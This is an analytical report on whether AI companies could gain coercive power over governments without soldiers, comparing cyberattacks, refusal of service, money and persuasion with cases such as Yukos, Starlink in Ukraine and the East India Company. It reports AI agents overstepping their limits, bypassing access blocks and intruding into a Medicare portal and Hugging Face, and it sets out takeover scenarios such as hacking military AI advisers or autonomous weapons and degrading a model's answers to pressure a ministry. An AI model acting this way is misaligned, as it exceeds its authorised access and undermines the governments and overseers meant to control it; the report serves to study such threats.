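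Mikhail Khodorkovsky resisted the Russian government. In 2003 he was the richest man in Russia and ran Yukos, one of the country's biggest oil companies. He funded opposition parties, and that February he raised official corruption with Vladimir Putin in a televised meeting. In June the authorities arrested Alexei Pichugin, a senior member of Yukos's security department, whom courts later convicted of murders that he denies. In July they arrested Khodorkovsky's business partner, Platon Lebedev. Khodorkovsky had time to leave Russia but stayed, and on 25 October armed security officers boarded his plane in Siberia and took him to Moscow. He spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him.

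The Russian state took Yukos by issuing tax bills that eventually came to more than $20 billion. Yukos could not pay, partly because courts had frozen its assets. In December 2004 it filed for bankruptcy in Houston as Russia prepared to auction its main oil-producing subsidiary. An American judge barred the expected buyer, the state gas company Gazprom, from taking part in the sale, but Russia held the auction anyway. An unknown firm won, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. Yukos itself was bankrupt by August 2006.

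The former majority owners of the oil company Yukos won a $50 billion arbitration award against Russia in 2014. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, but Russia has still not paid. The owners have had to look for Russian state property in countries whose courts and police might help them seize it.

### Why the companies obeyed

Khodorkovsky's arrest made visible the force that backs a government's orders to companies. When a company ignores an order, the government can fine it. If it ignores the fine, a court can take the money from its bank account, and if its managers keep breaking the law, police can arrest them. Most companies obey long before that because they expect each of these steps to work.

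Anthropic faced severe penalties in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation of the export rules. Without a criminal trial, the Commerce Department can also impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If it had counted one violation for each of a million foreign users, the maximum would have been about $374 billion. A court would be unlikely to approve anything close to that, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly have told investors to ignore the possibility.

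The penalties also apply to employees, because the statute in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* covers anyone who wilfully helps with a violation, as well as the person who commits it. To keep Fable 5 running, Amodei would have needed engineers to operate it and cloud companies to host it, and all of them would have risked prosecution. Suppose an engineer thought it 80 per cent likely that the order was illegal and that any prosecution would fail. The engineer would still have faced a one-in-five chance of conviction for keeping a product online for a few weeks. The order's doubtful legality therefore did little to weaken it at first. A coup plotter has a similar problem recruiting soldiers, but can promise them a share of power.

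Anthropic's two responses are consistent with this. It refused a demand when the main risk was losing business, and complied within hours when the risk included prison. But the demands also differed, since the Pentagon wanted the company to give up a principle permanently, while Lutnick wanted it to withdraw two products that Anthropic hoped to restore soon. Anthropic also believes that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a fair legal process. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence of how a company willing to break the law would act.

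Lutnick's order barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, but the company kept the models, and its American employees could still lawfully use them. To stop a company from using its own AI in secret, a government would need a different order, and would first have to find out what the company was doing. Ma and Khodorkovsky challenged their governments in public, whereas someone planning a power grab would presumably try to hide it until it was too late for the police to stop them.

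### What holds governments back

American courts restrained the government, but slowly. The San Francisco judge suspended one of the Pentagon's designations within a month, but her final ruling came only days before the 180-day deadline for removing Claude. The designation that the Washington court upheld stayed in force. Courts also lack soldiers, and they could protect Anthropic because American officials generally obey them. The Yukos award is still unpaid because Russian officials do not generally obey courts.

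Officials may also need what the company sells. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude. Mythos 5's shutdown in June weakened the cyber defences of American allies, according to Axios. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. This gave Anthropic some bargaining power and probably helps explain why the ban lasted 18 days, but the government still imposed the ban and got concessions before lifting it.

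Companies have had more success persuading the government not to use its power. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies had lunch at the White House and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Trump signed it. The companies are to monitor their models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's computers, and hire outside auditors, who will report to an independent committee at each company.

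That committee is the company's own board of directors, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. The companies got these terms in the same month that OpenAI confirmed its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, promised "consequences" for anyone who broke the agreement but did not say what they would be.

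Görgen argues that the signing turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. The signing is certainly evidence of influence, like that of rich American taxpayers over Congress in the 1920s. Such influence can matter more than force if it persuades a government not to act until a company is too strong to stop. But this influence depends on who is in office. Trump said on the day of the signing that the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory problems, and the signing left in place the export powers that Lutnick had used in June.

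## Can the ability to mount cyberattacks take the place of soldiers?

Of an AI company's assets, the ability to mount cyberattacks most resembles force, because it can be used against a government's will. An attacker can break into a government's computers to steal files, shut down systems or damage machinery without its cooperation, whereas lobbying works only if an official is willing to listen.

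Some cyberattacks do physical damage. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to American and Israeli intelligence, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. An attack on a hospital or a water system could kill people. But when hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand, which they could do because no soldiers were there to stop them.

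### What AI agents have broken into

AI models can now find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, as Amazon's researchers showed with Claude Fable 5. Some of the most useful evidence of how far such models can reach comes from incidents that nobody seems to have intended. OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own using the web and other software, have entered other people's systems several times. In June 2026, one of them was researching public spending on medicines on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, it reportedly got past repeated access blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government revealed the incident in September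 and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

In an incident that OpenAI considers more serious, one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has found, and attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model. Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reports that the agent also accessed four other public services. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

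OpenAI says the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. These incidents are therefore evidence of what the agents can access, but not of whether OpenAI would use them against a government. Even the evidence about access is imperfect, because a statistics portal is presumably an easier target than a military command network, and a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents tried and failed. Still, an agent with an innocent task ended up writing files to a government server, so someone who deliberately directed thousands of agents to attack a government would probably get further.

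A company's leaders could have a considerable lead in hacking before any government agency measured it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most capable AI systems will first operate inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never leave. The Hugging Face case fits this argument, since OpenAI's customers had no access to the model mainly responsible.

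### Why cyber threats rarely win concessions

Breaking into a government's computers is much easier than making the government obey. The best-known attempt to measure the difference is *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, which found that 11 of 192 episodes of cyber conflict between rival states (5.7 per cent) produced a visible concession. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) covered 272 operations between 2000 and 2016 and again found 11 concessions, some of them only temporary. Most came from years-long American counterespionage operations against China or Russia. In every case the attacking state also used other means, such as diplomacy, sanctions or military threats.

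Newsome (2018), in a review of *Cyber Strategy*, calls the 5.7 per cent figure misleading because most of the attackers never tried to change anyone's behaviour. Spies, for example, want to steal secrets without the victim noticing. The objection is fair, and we can roughly correct the later count by leaving out its 148 espionage operations, which raises the success rate from 4 to about 9 per cent. If all 11 concessions came from the 35 operations that aimed to degrade or destroy the target's systems, the rate for that group would be 31 per cent. That is a generous upper limit, and the states behind these operations also had armies and sanctions to back up their hackers.

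The dataset's makers later reported through the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that it had grown to 433 incidents up to 2020 and that the share with concessions had fallen from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent. Both percentages work out at about 12 concessions, so the 167 added incidents included hardly any new concessions. The researchers also rated severity from one to ten, where ten means mass death, and rated no incident above six.

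*Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov 2017) compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the battlefield. The hackers struggled even to react to events there. Data from Syria gave a similar result. The Carnegie Endowment compares Russia's long cyber campaign against Ukrainian civilian infrastructure with the strategic bombing of cities, which has a poor record of making governments give in. Cyberattacks can also make the target more determined to resist. After Iran launched destructive attacks on Albania for hosting a conference of an Iranian opposition group, Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered asking its NATO allies for help.

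None of these counts includes criminals who use cyberattacks to extort money. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American east coast, paid about $4.4 million to a gang that had locked its computers. Political demands occasionally work against companies too. In 2014 hackers leaked Sony Pictures' confidential files and demanded that it withhold *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Cinemas and then Sony gave in, although Sony soon released the film for download. *Cyber Strategy* counts the attack as a failure, a judgement Newsome questions.

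Why do criminals succeed where states mostly fail? According to *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023), a coercive threat works only if the victim understands the demand, believes the threat, expects refusing to be worse than giving in, and trusts the attacker to stop once the demand is met.

Suppose the victim puts the chance of an attack at q if it refuses and r if it complies, and expects an attack to do harm H. It should comply only if (q − r)H is greater than C, what it would lose by meeting the demand. A business that faces $50 million of disruption, with q at 90 per cent and r at 20 per cent, should be willing to pay up to $35 million, and the gang usually asks for less. If an AI company ordered a government to give up power, C would be enormous. The government would also have little reason to think the company would leave its networks alone afterwards, so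 r would be close to q, and increasing H would make little difference.

Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) gives more specific reasons for doubting that hackers can replace soldiers. One is that hackers, unlike an army parading its tanks, can lose a capability by demonstrating it. To make a threat believable, they have to prove that they can get into a network, which reveals something about how, and the defenders can then close the gap.

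Gartzke's second reason is that the damage rarely lasts. A Lawfare article setting out his argument calls most cyberattacks "soft kills", which the victim can reverse fairly quickly and at moderate cost. The attacker gains something permanent only by exploiting the disruption in some other way, usually with physical force. Gartzke therefore expects cyberattacks to help states that are already strong more than challengers without armies. An AI company trying to take over its own state would be such a challenger.

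Anonymity prevents retaliation against the attacker, but it also leaves the victim with nobody to give in to. "How does one surrender to no one in particular?" Gartzke asks. This problem is worse for a company than for a foreign state. Russia can let people guess that it was responsible for an attack, because the victim's police cannot arrest anyone in Moscow. If a company's leaders signed a threat against their own government, the police could identify and arrest them.

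Lonergan and Poznansky add that other forms of coercion usually fail too. German bombing did not make Britain surrender, and years of sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. This is true, but soldiers can still use force when a threat fails, while a hacker can only carry out the threat, which leaves the government in place.

### Which of these reasons AI weakens

The incident counts stop in 2020, before AI agents could carry out intrusions like the one at Hugging Face. They cover operations by teams of human specialists, who had few ways to break into systems and needed a long time to prepare each one, and AI changes some of these limits.

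The conflict between threats and secrecy is probably the easiest part to overcome. An article in War on the Rocks considers how states could make cyber threats work with "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. An attacker with three such flaws loses a third of its stock by revealing one as proof, but one whose models have found three hundred loses very little, and the victim has to worry about the rest. Speed would also help. The hackers in Ukraine could not keep up with the fighting, but a company with thousands of agents might be able to prepare an attack in the time an officer takes to plan a response.

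AI might also make the effects of a cyberattack last longer. Engineers can restore a power grid within hours once an attack has ended, but they would have much more trouble if AI agents broke in again each time they restored it. This would do more harm than a single outage and could last for days or weeks. However, if the agents ran in the company's own data centres, the government could cut the power or send people in. The company could run them on other people's computers, but the most capable models need specialised hardware that relatively few places have.

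Defenders can use AI too. A government or rival company with a model of similar quality could search for the same flaws and repair them, so the attacker's lead over defenders matters more than its absolute skill. If several companies have comparable models, a government can hire one against another, as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. A company with a large, secret lead would be much more dangerous, at least until the others caught up.

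AI does little to help with attribution or trust. The OpenAI incidents may even have given companies a new excuse, since a company can now plausibly say that an agent misbehaved. That excuse could be useful for sabotage or spying, but not for making demands, because the company would have to admit that it could start and stop the attack at will.

### Cyberattacks and the five jobs of force

Cyberattacks are worst at replacing soldiers when the task is to seize places and people. An intruder can copy a ministry's files or lock its staff out of their computers, but the minister can keep working by telephone from another building. An attacker also has difficulty keeping control of a network, because the people who maintain it can physically disconnect it. A hidden intruder can keep access for longer, but must avoid using it in any way the defenders would notice.

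Cyberattacks are more useful for punishing refusal than studies of states suggest. Those studies mostly concern harm to whole countries or institutions, but AI agents could target individuals. They could empty an official's bank account, publish private messages or plant false evidence, and do it to thousands of people at once. This would frighten many of them, but unlike prison, it would not physically prevent anyone from continuing to refuse, and banks and courts could undo some of the damage.

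Cyberattacks offer only indirect protection from arrest. A company that read the police's messages might learn of a raid in time for its chief executive to leave the country. Its agents could delete evidence or disrupt the courts' computers. None of this would stop officers who arrived with a warrant, and tampering with an investigation would give the police further grounds for arrest.

Cyber threats against governments have little credibility on their own, for the reasons Gartzke and Lonergan give, but hacking could help a coup by changing what officers believe about each other, on which its success heavily depends. The Forethought researchers suggest that someone with exclusive access to powerful hacking tools could break into military communications and make a coup look certain to succeed. In another of their scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that most of the armed forces use for strategic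 advice and make it report to all its users at once that the coup has broad support. If Singh is right about how officers choose sides, such deception could be extremely effective. A capable intruder might also have cut off Erdoğan's phone broadcast during the 2016 coup attempt.

Even so, the officers have to believe that somebody with troops is taking over. False messages could make a hundred rebels seem like ten thousand, but if a company had no rebels at all, officers would see that as soon as they looked outside. For now, hacking is much more useful to a plotter who already has some soldiers.

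### If the weapons are autonomous

Cyberattacks could more easily take the place of soldiers if weapons no longer needed crews. A hacker who breaks into a crewed tank's computer may be able to disable the tank, but cannot make the crew fire on their own government. A fully autonomous weapon has no crew to refuse, so someone who takes control of its software also controls the weapon. The Forethought researchers argue that once such weapons are widespread, an attacker could hack many of them at once, disable some and use the others to seize power.

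The attacker would need only part of the army. In past coups, a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, and the attacker could do that by disabling those units' machines. The captured robots could do the jobs that an ordinary cyberattack does worst, such as occupying buildings, guarding prisoners and keeping the police away from the company's leaders.

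The researchers give two reasons why a small group might manage to break into so many different systems at once. The group could have far better hacking models than anyone defending the weapons, and the weapons might share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry. Suppose an army uses five types of robot and the intruder has an even chance of getting into each. The chance of capturing all five is about 3 per cent if their flaws are unrelated, but 50 per cent if one flaw affects every type.

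Gartzke's point about temporary effects still applies, because the army would try to regain control of its machines. Engineers might do this remotely, and robots that did not get fuel, ammunition or repairs would eventually stop. But a coup can be over in a day or two. If the robots had detained the government's leaders and the remaining officers believed the coup had succeeded, retaking the software on the third day might be too late. The intruder would then need people or other machines to govern, and governing is harder than seizing power.

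In the researchers' example, the hacker is a president, who already has legal authority over the armed forces and can order crewed units to stay in barracks. A company's chief executive would have to disable or deceive those units. In April 2025 the researchers judged that existing military systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them, and most military equipment is still crewed or offline. How long that lasts depends on what armed forces buy and whether they let one supplier's software run most of their equipment.

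## Can control of money and essential services take the place of force?

Technology companies run services that armies, courts and ministries depend on. A company can switch off such a service, often lawfully, and cause some of the same disruption as a cyberattack without breaking into anything. A company that does this to put pressure on someone is using refusal of service.

### Bremmer and Walt

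Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in "The Technopolar Moment" (Foreign Affairs, 2021) that a handful of technology companies now rival states in geopolitical influence. States have waged war, made law and provided public goods for nearly 400 years. Bremmer wrote in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that the internet could end that system. In a passage quoted by The Week, he says that the companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, which he thinks regulators cannot fully reach. He also admits that the companies face constraints, since they must satisfy shareholders, employees and users, and their servers are on some state's territory.

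Bremmer's follow-up, "The Technopolar Paradox" (2025), extends the claim. The Living Library quotes him as saying the companies' sovereignty now covers "increasingly, the physical world". But the danger named in the follow-up's subtitle is a "fusion" of tech power and state power, rather than companies displacing governments. The title of GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* also shifts the focus away from conflict between companies and governments.

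Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to the first essay in a November 2021 article in Foreign Policy. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces his main points. He argues that governments grant companies their limited liability and legal personality. A government also suddenly cut off the Chinese firm Huawei from chips it needed by blocking the sales. In an emergency, people turn to the state, not to Apple's chief executive. States also control "the ultimate weapon: the legitimate use of force", for which citizens in nearly every country are willing to risk their lives.

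Bremmer and Walt are partly answering different questions. Bremmer asks who shapes events, while Walt asks who would win a confrontation. Walt's question is closer to whether a firm could seize power, but he wrote before anyone had seen how an army copes when a company controls its communications during a war.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukrainian troops use Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to fly drones, aim artillery and talk to each other. Musk or SpaceX has restricted it at least four times, and different people made those decisions.

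In September 2022 Ukraine asked for Starlink coverage as far as the Crimean port of Sevastopol so that it could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused and said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023). His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later conceded that the account was flawed.

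Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that around 30 September Musk had Starlink coverage switched off over parts of the front, including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake (reprinted in Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025). At least a hundred terminals lost their connection, artillery units struggled to hit targets, and a Ukrainian military official said that the encirclement of Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX calls the report inaccurate but has not said what is wrong with it. Reuters found no government order behind the shutoff, though some senior American officials shared Musk's fear that Russia might use nuclear weapons. Ukraine still went on to take Beryslav and Kherson.

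The third restriction was aimed at Russia, whose troops had been using smuggled terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX agreed with the Ukrainian government to disconnect every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a Ukrainian register. A source on Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia then made fewer assaults in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The source had an interest in saying so, but OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, also reported that Russian communications were worse for several days, though Russia kept fighting. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected inconvenience and inefficiency but no collapse of command, because the troops still had radios and fibre-optic cables.

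The most serious case began on 14 October 2026, when Ukrainian drones started losing their connection at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour. Ukraine relies on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. At one point the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). President Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections.

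Who gave the order is still disputed. Two American officials and a Western one said it came from inside the White House (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)). A senior American official denied that the president had asked for it, and Musk wrote that only the military or the president could set such limits. Five days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown and that it had caused confusion in the administration (quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026)). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* gives a similar account. All these reports rely on unnamed sources. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate, calling the matter contractual, and two Democratic senators gave Musk until 30 November to confirm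 that SpaceX had kept its records (YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026)).

The pressure seems to have backfired at first. President Zelensky said on 15 October that Ukraine would resume its refinery strikes, and Ukraine hit a refinery as the service was being restored (Ravid, *Ukraine hits Russian refinery as Starlink satellite services are restored*, 2026). By 24 October, Ukraine's defence minister had said that the limits were gone, but they were back by 12 November. Three days later, Zelensky said they were making it harder to intercept Russian drones (Scripps News, *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses ahead of winter*, 2026).

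Even if Musk acted alone in October, he was pushing Ukraine in the direction Trump wanted. But he did threaten his own government once, during a public quarrel in June 2025. Trump threatened to end the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. NASA's lawyers were worried enough to study whether this counted as notice to end the contract. Musk soon withdrew the threat. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts at the time, so carrying out the threat would have hurt both sides.

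Refusing a service can also work without changing anyone's mind. Musk made no demand of the Ukrainian soldiers at Beryslav, but they could no longer carry out their plan. This is closer to force than a threat is, although it stopped only one operation.

### Microsoft, a court and an army unit

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions barred American companies from providing Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that it had never suspended services to the court as a whole, but the company did not explain exactly who had disconnected Khan. Whoever did it was responding to the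 American government's sanctions. The ICC's judges still refused in July to withdraw the warrant, and in October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

Microsoft made the second decision itself, without a government telling it to. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees protested, the company investigated, and on 25 September Smith announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft enforced its terms of service against part of a foreign army, which is more than most companies could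 do, but the unit apparently only had to change supplier.

### Why the leverage belongs mostly to states

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain the difference between these cases in "Weaponized Interdependence" (International Security, 2019). Most traffic on global networks for money and data runs through a few hubs, even though the networks look decentralised. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs legal jurisdiction over the company that runs the hub and institutions that can make the company comply.

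Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. SWIFT ran the system and wanted to stay neutral, but governments decided when it would cut banks off. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks because European law required it to, and American politicians were also threatening it with sanctions.

An AI company, likewise, can cut off a foreign customer if its home government agrees or doesn't care. If that government objects, the officials who could order a shutdown can also forbid one, and they can send police to enforce the ban. A company might gain some freedom by spreading its data centres and staff over several countries, but each country would then have jurisdiction over part of it. The United States also doesn't own all the chokepoints. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in Programmable Mutter, describes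 a 2025 essay he wrote with Newman about other countries acquiring their own, such as China's hold on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

### How often economic pressure works

The largest body of evidence on this kind of pressure concerns sanctions imposed by states. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, about 35 per cent. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9. A later edition covered more cases and found a similar overall rate. About half of the attempts to win modest changes succeeded, compared with about 30 per cent of attempts to change a regime.

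Robert Pape, in "Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work" (International Security, 1997), re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, which lowers the success rate to about 4 per cent. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. In eight more the target had never conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

Elliott replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions could replace military force, while she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions had helped, often alongside other measures. Her test is probably the fairer way to judge sanctions as a tool of foreign policy. But Pape's test is the relevant one for a company without soldiers, which could not reproduce his 18 cases of force.

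Both counts may underestimate economic pressure because they leave out threats that worked without being carried out. A government might quietly drop a plan to regulate an AI company because officials feared losing its services. The company would have exercised real power, and no dataset would record it. But that would be power over a particular policy, like that of the American taxpayers in the 1920s, and governments usually resist much harder against demands to give up office.

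### How refusal wears out

A company that can cut off a service can prove its power more easily than a hacker can. A hacker who demonstrates a software flaw alerts the victim, who can then fix it. The company can switch its service off for an hour, restore it, and still be able to cut it off again. But the demonstration also gives every customer a reason to look for another supplier.

By 9 February 2026, four days after SpaceX cut Russia's Starlink signal, Russia was sending large numbers of other satellite terminals to the front. By November, according to Ukrainian intelligence, it was using its own new satellite network, Rassvet, for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). A full replacement may still be years away. Gutterman, in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*,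 describes faulty satellites and a shortage of ground terminals. Withholding a service that is hard to copy can therefore do damage for a long time, even if the target finds a poor substitute within days.

A government can also take over the service if the company's data centres are on its territory. Suppose, for illustration, that an outage costs a country $2 billion a day and giving in to the company would cost it $100 billion. The government should hold out if it can find another supplier within 50 days. If police can seize the data centres and get them running again in three days, the outage costs only $6 billion. A company therefore has less leverage over its own government than over a foreign one that cannot reach its buildings.

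Seizing a company's facilities can be legally and practically difficult. In April 1952 President Truman took over American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but in June the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A government that seized a data centre would also need engineers who could run it, and the company might already have deleted or encrypted the model. Most engineers would probably cooperate, for the same reason that few would have kept Fable 5 running against the Commerce Department's order. The company's threat would be strongest if no competitor had a comparable model and the armed forces could not operate without it.

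### What money can buy

In a strong state, a company can use money to hire excellent lawyers, who can delay a government for years. It can also hire guards, within legal limits. Money can also help decide who governs. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, and then ran DOGE from inside the administration. But spending does not reliably produce the desired result. In April 2025, Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a judicial election in Wisconsin, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points. Two months later, Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Officials who owe their jobs to a donor still control the police, and the donor cannot force them to stay loyal.

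A frontier AI company could afford an army. Twenty thousand soldiers at $200,000 each would cost $4 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026. But the company would have to recruit, train and arm them in a country where doing so is illegal and the existing army is much larger. It might try to bribe serving officers instead. If it approached 20 officers and each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the offer, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. Officers who took the money would still want to be on the winning side, and could keep the bribe while doing nothing. A rich company would have a much better chance in countries where the state barely pays its soldiers or barely controls its territory.

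AI companies might also influence people with guns by persuading users or by exploiting the private information users give them. A company could adjust what a popular model tells soldiers about a political crisis, or blackmail an official with their conversations. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, kept files on politicians, and presidents hesitated to dismiss him, but he also had a federal police agency. Blackmail might keep a few officials quiet at a critical moment, but a company that tried it on hundreds would soon have many frightened enemies with the power to arrest its leaders. Mass persuasion could matter more, particularly if it convinced officers that nobody would defend the government, but it would still depend on other people using or withholding force.

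### The five jobs of force

| Job | Refusal of service | Money | Persuasion and private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes places and people | No | Only by hiring people who will break the law | Only by winning over people with weapons |
| Holds what it has seized | No | The same, for as long as the hired people stay loyal | The same, for as long as they stay convinced |
| Punishes refusal | Yes, until the target finds a substitute | Partly, through lawsuits and by funding opponents | Yes, against individuals with secrets |
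| Protects from arrest | Weakly, if officials need the service | Delays arrest, or pays for a flight abroad | Weakly, through officials who fear exposure |
| Makes threats believed | Yes, for a shutdown itself | Yes, for legal and political threats | Partly, because blackmailers may not keep their word |

These substitutes for force work best as punishment, and an AI company could punish in more ways than a satellite operator could. It could lock a ministry out of the software its staff use all day, or quietly make its answers worse. The company's leaders still could not detain the minister or stop the police from detaining them.

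Refusing service would be more dangerous on the day of a coup, because a substitute that took even a week to arrange would come too late. A company that cut the army's satellite links that morning could slow the units most likely to defend the government, but it would still need someone else's soldiers to arrest the president.

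## How did earlier companies get armies, and how did they lose them?

Some earlier companies had their own soldiers. States gave chartered trading companies monopolies, and often the right to raise troops, wage war and govern. The English East India Company used these rights more extensively than any other. At one point it had more soldiers than Britain did, but the British government took control of them without having to fight the company.

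### From a charter to an army

In 1600, Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company, giving a group of London merchants the sole English right to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and the power to make laws for their own people there. The journey to India took about five months. The Crown could neither protect ships nor settle disputes at that distance, so it let the merchants do both at their own expense. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces the growth of these powers through the Company's charters and the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders. From 1661, the Company could send out its own warships and soldiers, choose their commanders, and make peace with non-Christian rulers. By 1677, it governed Bombay and could mint its own money.

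For a long time the English East India Company had only small garrisons in forts around its trading posts, and they were no match for a strong Indian state. In 1686 the Company went to war with the Mughal empire, which then ruled most of India. The Company lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine to get its trading rights back.

The empire broke up after 1707, and provincial governors became independent rulers. While fighting each other in southern India, the Company and the French East India Company learned to drill Indian infantrymen, known as sepoys, in the European way. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it in January 1757 and met the nawab's army at Plassey in June. Clive had about 3,100 men and eight cannon, and the nawab had roughly 50,000 men.

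Clive had arranged most of the result beforehand. He had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior commanders, and Bengal's biggest bankers supported the plot. Much of the nawab's army stood still during the battle, and fewer than 30 men on the Company's side died. Plassey therefore resembled a coup as much as a conquest. The Company's small force helped mainly by giving commanders who already disliked the nawab reason to expect him to lose. Singh thinks officers look for such signs of who will win when they choose sides.

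In 1764 the Company defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies in a much harder battle, at Buxar, and the next year the emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 20 million subjects, an income of between five and six million pounds a year and an army of 50,000. That income was about £110 a year for each soldier, when a sepoy's pay was something like £10. Clive was defending his own record and probably made the arrangement sound better than it was, since the Company ran out of money three years later. But unlike a trading garrison, the arrangement could sustain itself, because taxes paid for soldiers who conquered more land for the Company to tax. The Company also paid its sepoys more regularly than many Indian rulers paid theirs, which helped it recruit.

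By 1803 the Company's army had grown to about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of the British Army, according to DT Next's *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*, a reprint of an essay by the historian William Dalrymple. Srivastava also says the Company's forces were larger than England's by 1800. The ratio depends on the year, since Britain had cut its army after peace with France in 1802 and had around 250,000 soldiers a decade later. Britain also had the Royal Navy, which controlled the only practical route between the Company's army and its head office in London. That office had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century.

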